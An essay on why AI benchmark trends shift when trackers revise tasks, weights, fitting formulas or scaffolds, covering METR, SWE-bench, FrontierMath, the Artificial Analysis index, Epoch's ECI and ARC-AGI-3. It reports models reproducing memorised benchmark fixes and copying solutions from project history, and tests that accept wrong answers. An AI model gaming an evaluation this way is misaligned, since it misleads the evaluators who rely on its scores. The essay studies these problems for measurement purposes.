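For o3, changing the tasks had a larger effect than changing the software. The new tasks alone added 22 minutes to its time horizon under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect, while switching from Vivaria to Inspect subtracted 16 minutes on the old tasks and added 3 on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed, but GPT-4o's fell by about a third from either change alone. METR's conclusion that the software had a small effect holds for the overall trend but not for every model.

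METR also ran two newer models on the old tasks under both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, a 34% increase, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. But when METR compared the models' success task by task, it found a statistically significant difference only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better under Vivaria, perhaps because of its prompts. The task-by-task comparison is the better test because a few lucky or unlucky runs on long tasks can change a time horizon substantially.

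This leaves some doubt about why GPT-4's results fell. METR tested the March 2023 version on the new tasks with the old software, so the software can't explain its 35% drop. METR did not include the November 2023 version, which fell 57%, in the software comparison. If Inspect affected that version's result as it did GPT-4o's, the new tasks account for only part of the drop.

### Faulty tests and leaked solutions in SWE-bench Verified

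SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a real problem and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. These became SWE-bench Verified, and most leading developers went on to report their models' scores on it.

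Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

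The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. One task's tests required a function with a particular name, so a working solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three faults. Another 5.1% had other problems.

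The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, not to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so at least that share is flawed. This is well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Scores would probably rise more slowly just below that ceiling, even if models were improving as fast as before.

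OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that the parameter came from training data about a later release of the software. This is contamination, which means that the training data included the answers or material that gave them away.

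To find out how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the solutions and could vary its approach. A judging model rated how much each answer revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models had memorised some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given only the task's identifier.

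This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points that added to their scores. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen, and argues that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect this exposure. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which matches the rise in scores over the last six months, though OpenAI does not say that memory explains every success on those tasks.

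A frozen-model test can't detect contamination, because contamination changes the model and not the benchmark. The new model has learned the answers instead of the skill. To detect it, evaluators need tasks that the model can't have seen.

### Problems with the successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. It draws longer tasks from public and private projects, and OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it. The day after the announcement, an essay on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. It mainly criticized the tests as too lenient. One task asked for registration without an email address, but its tests supplied an address every time. But in another task, the tests had preserved an old bug, so a correct solution would fail.

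Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, measured both kinds of error. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each three times, and had a language model judge the solutions independently. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. If a model's true success rate is *t*, those rates imply

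measured score = 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675t

Under this formula, a real gain of 20 points is measured as 13.5, and a perfect model scores 76%. Leading models have scored above 76%, so the error rates can't be the same for every model and task. Datacurve also had an interest in the result, and the sample was small.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed all the flagged tasks. The agents and researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark,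 compared with 4.1% in the other review.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If OpenAI is right that 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have got through lenient tests, guessed unstated requirements or already known the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying the solutions from the projects' stored history.

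Replacing one benchmark with another also changes how fast progress appears. Leading models gained about one point a month on SWE-bench Verified in the six months before OpenAI dropped it, and about seven points a month on SWE-bench Pro in its eight months. The periods do not match exactly, but the starting scores probably explain most of the difference. Models had little room left to improve above 75% on SWE-bench Verified, whereas they started on SWE-bench Pro at a level where many tasks were just coming within reach. A coding tracker that switched from the first to the second would show scores falling sharply, then rising much faster than before.

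### Tests that expose a changed benchmark

If two versions of a benchmark share tasks, evaluators can score those tasks separately. In an invented example, a publisher repairs 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and an old model's score rises from 50 to 62. The model goes from 45 to 47 correct on the 80 untouched tasks and from 5 to 15 on the repaired ones. The repaired tasks account for 10 points of the increase, and the other 2 come from noise or a change in the setup. FrontierMath has 203 untouched problems and METR's suite has 102 untouched tasks, enough for such a comparison.

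Trackers can also continue a trend across the revision by using only the tasks both versions share, because old and new models then face the same questions. This works less well for the strongest models, because at most 14 of METR's 31 long tasks can come from the old suite. The shared tasks would therefore provide little information about the time horizons that matter most today.

Re-running old models on the whole new version gives a fuller answer but costs more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records how Epoch avoided a full re-run when it fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the saved answers, and five model configurations gained a point. The other problem's statement was wrong, so the saved answers couldn't be reused. Epoch re-ran that problem for every model that had scored above 10%, and two of them solved it. The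 weaker models kept their old scores, which could each be too low by at most one problem in 48, or about two percentage points.

The best place to start an audit for unnoticed faults is with the tasks that the strongest models fail. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible. A weak model that solves 30 of the other 90 fails 70 tasks, and the impossible ones make up a seventh of those failures. A strong model that solves 85 of the 90 fails only 15, and the impossible ones make up two-thirds. This is why OpenAI could find so many flaws in 138 tasks, and why benchmarks tend to look worse as models improve.

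However, auditing only the tasks that models failed finds tests that are too strict and misses those that are too lenient, so the corrections can only raise scores. Auditing a random sample of passed tasks as well helps balance this. The audits of SWE-bench Pro found lenient tests partly because they covered tasks regardless of whether models had failed them. When AI models help with an audit, people should also check the proposed corrections, as Epoch did. Otherwise, the answer key could be revised to match the models' own answers, which would automatically raise their scores.

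Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's results on tasks its developer could have seen with its results on tasks kept private. This is possible with FrontierMath because OpenAI, which paid for it, has many of the solutions and Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. Contamination would produce a gap in this direction, but the second group has only 53 problems, so chance alone often creates a gap of seven or eight points. Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant.

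On Tier 4, the gap was reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI has and 55% of the 20 that it does not. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives similar figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, 18% and 50%. Having seen the solutions is unlikely to make a model do worse, so either the gap is due to chance, or the withheld problems are easier or had fewer errors in the old answer key. A plain comparison of the two groups can therefore falsely suggest contamination or hide it.

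Evaluators can allow for this by running models from developers that never had access. If those models also score ten points higher on the first group, its problems are easier. If the gap is larger for the developer with access, only the excess suggests contamination.

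## When a composite index changes its benchmarks, weights or formula

A composite index can change even if every benchmark in it stays the same, because its publisher also decides how to combine the results. In a weighted average, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a model's score comes from its own results and the published weights. Adding a new model doesn't affect the others, but a new weight can change every score. In an index fitted statistically to all results together, such as Epoch's ECI, one new result can change the scores of models that nobody has re-run.

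### GPT-6 Astra and the revisions of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index it scored 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original launch article, which put Astra five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* lists some large differences between Astra and Sol despite their equal scores. When Astra couldn't answer a question correctly, it guessed 51% of the time, compared with 92% for Sol. But Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of work from 44 occupations, and on banking support, scientific programming and long documents.

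Artificial Analysis published version 4.2 the next day. It added GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, and reduced the weights of GDPval-AA and the banking test. Astra now led Sol by four points. Version 4.3, released later in September, replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, and moved to the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. On version 4.3, Astra scored 53, level with Fable 5.1, and Sol scored 47.

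The table gives each test's share of the whole index. The shares come from Artificial Analysis's version history and, for version 4.1.1, partly from systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* and the category totals.

| Test | 4.1.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 20% | 10% | 10% | – |
| Banking support (𝜏³-Banking) | 14% | 5% | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5% | 5% |
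| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% (v2.1) | 10% (v2.1) | 10% (v4.0) | 10% (v4.0) |
| SciCode | 8% | 10% | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | – | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10% (Diamond) |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10% (v2, hard subset) |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | 15% |
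| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% | 10% | 10% (v1.1) |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% (v1.1) |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 5% | 5% | – |

The three models serve as a frozen-model test. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, Astra's score fell by 8 points, Fable 5.1's by 13 and Sol's by 14. Astra took the lead because its score fell the least. Its score went back up to 57 on version 5.0, which kept none of version 4.1.1's tests in their original form.

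Artificial Analysis (2026) presented version 4.2 as an early release of changes it had been planning for months. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but decided that models were improving too quickly to wait. It also wanted more realistic tasks and more private test sets, which developers cannot train on. The private share of the index rose from 20% to 40% with version 4.2, then to 45%, and to 60% in version 5.0.

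Critics objected to the timing. In a Hacker News discussion, *This is really a great achievement*, one commenter agreed that the old index was clearly bad, because Astra was much better than Sol, but thought it unscientific to adjust the index in this way. Another replied that evaluators tend to make such changes after a bad result rather than after one that looks fine, and suggested committing in advance to a re-analysis, whatever the results.

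This criticism can be right even if the new index is better. A publisher that re-examines only surprising results will leave in place any errors that produce expected ones, and its index will gradually come to match what people already believe. The planning that Artificial Analysis describes is a partial answer, since a test like AA-Briefcase takes time to build. But TNW's list of Astra's original results includes a gain of about 80 Elo points on long-horizon knowledge work, which is what AA-Briefcase measures. Artificial Analysis therefore probably knew how Astra had done on AA-Briefcase before giving the test 15% of the index.

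The new order also matches Lee's ECI scores, 166 for Astra and 162 for Sol, which come from a much wider set of benchmarks and a different formula. Astra is therefore probably the better model, but these scores can't confirm a six-point lead because the two indices use different scales.

The original scores are now hard to find. The launch article (Artificial Analysis, 2026) now shows 53 and 47 under the date of 9 September. The original 61 still appears in Willison's quotation, in TNW's report and in an early copy of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The article also gives Astra's lead over Sol on the company's separate index of coding agents, which was two points in the original text and is seven in the current one.

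### Where the six points came from

Because the weights are public, anyone can break a weighted average down into its parts. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, does this for the category scores of version 5.0. One model's lead over another is the sum of their score differences on each test, each multiplied by that test's weight. Astra's lead over Sol in version 4.3 breaks down as follows.

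| Test | Astra minus Sol | Weight | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 41 points | 5% | 2.05 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.2 points | 10% | 1.92 |
| AA-Briefcase | about 90 Elo (4.5 points) | 15% | 0.68 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 9 points | 5% | 0.45 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 points | 10% | 0.40 |
| GDP.pdf | 4 points | 10% | 0.40 |
| GDPval-AA | about −45 Elo (−2.25 points) | 10% | −0.23 |
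| Total | | 65% | 5.67 |

The other four tests, which carry 35% of the weight, must account for the remaining 0.3 points or so. That figure could be off by up to a point either way because the published scores of 53 and 47 are rounded.

Two of the tests produce Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis has to convert before averaging. It subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so 90 Elo points become 4.5 percentage points. It also freezes each model's rating when the model enters the index, so that later contests don't change its score. systems-analysis.ru reports this formula for GDPval-AA in version 4.1, and the company's current methodology gives it for AA-Briefcase. Version 4.3 came between them and probably used it too. Artificial Analysis' report on GPT-6.1 Sol (2026), published while some form of version 4.3 was in use, gives gains of 4 and 5 points on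 the two tests, which fits a converted scale. The exact formula matters little here, because dividing by 1,000 would only have raised the two ratings' combined contribution to Astra's lead from 0.45 points to 0.9.

The same arithmetic explains about half of the four-point lead that appeared with version 4.2. The two new tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, added about 1.1 points. Reweighting two existing tests, GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience, added about 0.9. The rest must come from the smaller weight for banking support, the other changes to the list, some grading repairs made at the same time, and rounding.

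Evaluators can check how much a lead depends on any one test by dropping it and spreading its weight over the others. If the lead is *L*, and a test with weight *w* shows a difference of *g*, then

lead without the test = (L − w × g) ÷ (1 − w)

Without Terminal-Bench, Astra's lead over Sol is (6 − 1.92) ÷ 0.9, or about 4.5 points. Without the non-hallucination score it is 4.2, and without both it is 2.4. Dropping any one of the other tests in the table changes the lead by less than a point. Astra stays ahead in every case, but more than half of its lead comes from Terminal-Bench and the non-hallucination score, which together make up 15% of the index.

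The tie with Fable 5.1 is much more fragile. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 52.0%, a difference that accounts for 0.7 points of the index. If the two models were exactly tied, dropping that test would put Fable 5.1 ahead by 0.8 points. Epoch's figures also depend on the choice of tests. Lee puts Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, but three points behind (164 to 167) on software engineering benchmarks alone.

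### How version 5.0 widened the gap to open models

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5.0 and reported that the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run) was now 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 points in version 4.3. On a chart that joined the two versions, open models would seem to have lost most of a year's progress in a single day.

Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Four new tests account for at least 11 points of that 12-point gap, although they make up only half of the index. Opus 5.5 led Kimi by 31 points on HLE-Diamond (worth 3.1 points on the index), 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science (3.75) and 16 on the new version of CritPt (1.6). On FrontierCode it beat every open model by at least 18 points, which is worth at least 2.7 on the index.

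Part of the widening also comes from a stretched scale. Artificial Analysis scores each model at several levels of reasoning effort, so the range between a model's scores at its lowest and highest levels can be compared across versions. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this range grew from 10 points in version 4.3 to 20 in version 5.0, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 it grew from 20 to 29. At those rates, the gap to open models would have grown from 3 points to between 4 and 6. It grew to 12, so open models must be weaker on the new tests in particular.

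Developers of open models may have tuned them to the old public tests, which the private ones would now reveal. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. The new tests may cover skills in which open models had always been further behind. In that case, the 3-point gap understated the difference in general ability, and the 12-point gap isn't evidence that anything happened in October.

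The gap also depends on the choice of model. Kimi's developer had not released the model's weights when version 5.0 came out. The best score among models that people could download was 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

### The formula behind the Epoch index

Epoch's index has no weights for a publisher to adjust. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

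score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

*C* is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ outputs a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when its input is 0, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model's ECI must rise by about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

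Epoch has only the scores, so it has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, choosing the values that best predicted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and it publishes the average. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current fit.

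Because ECI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties jointly, new data can change an old model's score. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and an estimated difficulty of 150. An old model that scored 60% on it then has an implied capability of about 154. If results from newer models lower the estimated difficulty to 147, the same 60% implies about 151. The old model's ECI will fall without anyone retesting it, but by less than three points because it also depends on other benchmarks.

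Such shifts may tend to lower new records after they are published. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them. If later results correct this, the values of models that did well on those benchmarks will fall.

### What the two fixed models do

The formula alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues settled this by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch instead stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

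ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

In the 2025 paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.81, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On the ECI scale, o3 would be at 130 + 20 × 0.70 ÷ 0.84, or 146.7. Suppose new data raise only the estimate for GPT-5, to 2.70. GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition, even though its estimate is the only one that changed. The score for o3 would drop to 145.7, and a newer model with a raw capability of 3.50 would drop from 170.2 to 168.0.

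An error in measuring either fixed model thus affects every other model's score, and the effect grows with distance from the two. This matters for current models, since the November 2026 record of 174 is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because GPT-5's score is fixed, a frozen-model test that uses it will always find no change.

The choice of fixed models cannot, however, create a false acceleration. In the example, the whole scale shrinks by about 6%, so the yearly gains in points before and after any given date shrink by the same proportion, and their ratio stays the same. Epoch AI therefore warns that only changes in the slope of an ECI trend are meaningful, not the slope itself. Epoch also says that it may revisit its choice of fixed points. If it does, readers will have to convert any older figures they have saved.

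### Choices made before the fit

Before calculating the ECI, Epoch takes a model's highest score on each benchmark if it has results from several levels of reasoning effort or several hosts. The ECI may therefore combine results from settings that nobody would use together. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* also shows each model at its best level of effort, but takes the whole score from a single setting.

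Taking each model's highest score across settings favours models that people have tested in more settings, because it selects lucky runs. Suppose five settings are equally good and each measured score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will on average be about 2.3 points too high. If recent models have been tested in more settings than older ones, this alone will make progress look slightly faster.

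Epoch also adjusts for faulty answer keys. It puts the error rate of the original FrontierMath at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, and rescales the old scores so that the highest possible one counts as 100%:

adjusted score = original score ÷ (1 − 0.43)

The adjustment raises a score of 40% on Tiers 1–3 to 70%, and a score of 5% to 9%. It assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem, and that models would have solved the faulty problems as often as the sound ones. If the errors are mostly in problems too hard for a weak model, that model lost few points to them and the adjustment raises its score too much.

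Tier 4 scores from before and after the audit can be used to check the adjustment. GPT-5 Pro's original 12.5% becomes 20.8% when divided by 0.6, close to the 19.5% it scored on the corrected version. But GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6% becomes 66%, 12 points below its corrected score of 78%. Differences in how people ran the model may explain some of that gap. Epoch discards the old score when it has a new one, so the adjustment affects only models that were never re-run. If the adjusted scores are also too low for other strong models from before the audit, later models will look further ahead of them than they are.

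Epoch's list of benchmarks includes METR's time horizons, so a correction to those horizons can shift the ECI. Agreement between the two trackers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### METR's fitting mistake

METR uses almost the same curve as Epoch, with the length of a task in place of a benchmark's difficulty. According to METR, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

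p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. METR fits *h* and *β* for each model separately, so a new model cannot change the horizon of an old one. A change in the fitting method can change all of them.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software fitted its curves incorrectly. It was supposed to find the curve that made a model's actual successes and failures most likely, but it also applied a penalty proportional to the square of the curve's slope (β²), which made every curve a little too flat. This raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones.

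A simplified example shows why. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks. With β = 1, its chance of success falls to 50% at 4 hours, which is its horizon. With β = 0.9, a flatter curve through the same point, its horizon is 4 hours 40 minutes. A weak model that succeeds at 20% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 15 minutes with the steeper curve and about 13 minutes with the flatter one. The strong model's horizon goes from 16 times the weak one's to almost 22 times, although neither model's results have changed.

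Correcting the mistake by removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed the long-run trend much less. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, and at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days since 2023, horizons had doubled almost nine times by early 2026. Lowering only the end of the trend line by 20% would therefore increase the doubling time from 131 days to about 136.

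METR also tested choices that were not mistakes, and some had larger effects. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR considers most of these alternatives to be within its published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR found that a curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, but it uses a different curve.

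The current formula can lower a model's horizon when its performance improves. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon dropped to 9 hours. The fitted curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so the few that occur flatten it. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length.

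### Recomputing old data and comparing vintages

The effect of METR's correction was easy to measure because METR could apply the new formula to the results it already had. This check takes less work than any of the others because nobody has to run a model. When a tracker changes its formula and its data at the same time, applying the new formula to the old data separates the two effects. For example, if a model's published score rises from 140 to 143 after a revision, and the new formula gives 142 on the old data, then two of the three points come from the formula and one from the data.

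A weighted average is harder to recompute if its list of tests has changed, because old models may have no scores on the new tests. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 and switched to the ECI, because version 5 covered only the newest models and the chart could no longer reach back to 2023. Alongside version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index for long-term comparisons. It uses item response theory, like the ECI, so it should be able to compare models released years apart, but its past values may also change as new data arrive.

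Dropping one component at a time also works for statistical models, although it requires refitting the model each time. METR did this by removing its public tasks, about 15% of the suite. For most models the 50% horizon changed by only 5–10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few tasks on optimising AI software accounted for most of the difference. METR found no sign that the model had trained on those tasks, and concluded that a handful of tasks can greatly affect a single horizon.

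If a tracker publishes neither its old data nor its code, a reader can still compare saved copies of the index from different dates. Saved copies are necessary because Epoch's list of benchmarks always describes the current fit, and Artificial Analysis replaced the figures in its launch article. With two copies of the ECI, a reader can plot each model's change against its old score. If the changes grow steadily with distance from 130 and 150, the estimate for one of the models fixed at those scores has probably moved. If only the models tested on a particular benchmark have shifted, Epoch has probably re-estimated or rescaled that benchmark. A change in only one model's score suggests a new or corrected result for that model.

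## Changing the software around the model

A tracker can record a jump when someone changes the scaffold, the software around the model, even if the tasks, weights and formula stay the same. The scaffold is little more than a prompt on a multiple-choice test, but on a task with many steps it determines what the model can do and how much it can remember.

### What a scaffold controls

The prompt describes the task. In its prompt for SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the project's tests, because the original tests will be used to grade the solution. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function while tidying up the code and fail those tests despite a working fix. The tools determine what the model can do, and in Epoch's basic scaffold it can run commands and edit files.

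The scaffold also supplies the model's memory. A language model doesn't retain earlier steps by itself, so at each step the scaffold sends it the instructions, some record of what has happened and the latest result. Many models write private reasoning before their visible reply, and the scaffold can send that reasoning back at the next step or drop it. If the scaffold drops it, the model receives a record of its earlier actions without the reasoning behind them.

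A long task can involve more text than fits in the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text it can read at once. The scaffold may then delete the oldest messages (truncation) or have the model replace them with a summary (compaction). Truncation can remove the step where the model discovered something important, while a summary can keep the discovery but lose details.

### Why memory matters in ARC-AGI-3

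In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and takes one action at a time. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by experimenting, then apply them on later, harder levels.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) sets out the scoring. For every level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

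level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

ARC Prize caps the ratio at 1.15. Because the ratio is squared, wasted actions lower the score sharply. If the human baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 25 gets 64% for the level, and one that takes 40 gets 25%. ARC Prize also stops a model that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so it never reaches the later levels, which carry more weight. A scaffold that makes a model forget what it has learned can therefore lower its score on the current level and all the remaining ones.

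ARC Prize originally ran every model with the same short prompt and no tools, and excluded scaffolds from its official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who had prepared it for the games. To show how scaffolds could inflate scores, it published one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tested those scaffolds on the others. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

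Models did very badly under the official rules, with a best score of 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out how two newer models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. OpenAI then examined replays of its own GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the scaffold.

### The two settings

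OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. This is a frozen-model test, so apart from noise the scaffold change accounts for all 25 points. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but both settings are general, and it also uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent.

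The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those scores come from different games as well as different models and scaffolds. Opus 5's score is from the semi-private games, a separate set of 55 that ARC Prize uses for its official results. Sol's official score on that set was 7.8%. Comparing 7.8% with 38.3% would credit the two settings with more than 30 points, but the comparison on the same games gives 25.

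There is no reliable way to convert a score from one set of games to the other. ARC Prize's launch paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but by November 2026 its testing policy described the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's two official scores fit the launch paper's description.

### GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing its model's memory, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort.

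| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

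Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so subtracting a fixed number can't correct for the difference. The harness also changes how much extra reasoning appears to help. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points under the Standard harness but less than one under the Provider Adapter, partly because a score of 98% leaves almost no room to improve. OpenAI noticed that Sol had to reinterpret the game before every action when it lacked its past reasoning. If Astra had to do the same, extra thinking would have made up for some of the missing memory.

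Under the Standard harness, Astra unexpectedly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, the model may have put more of its thinking into its visible replies, which this harness does carry forward. Chance could also have played a part, because ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages. For the same reason, the small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little.

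The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved both with and without it, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. If a scaffold wastes a model's work, a chart of score against cost will therefore misplace the model on both axes. All 12 runs also exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, it would have published neither of Astra's records.

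### From 7.8% to 99.9%

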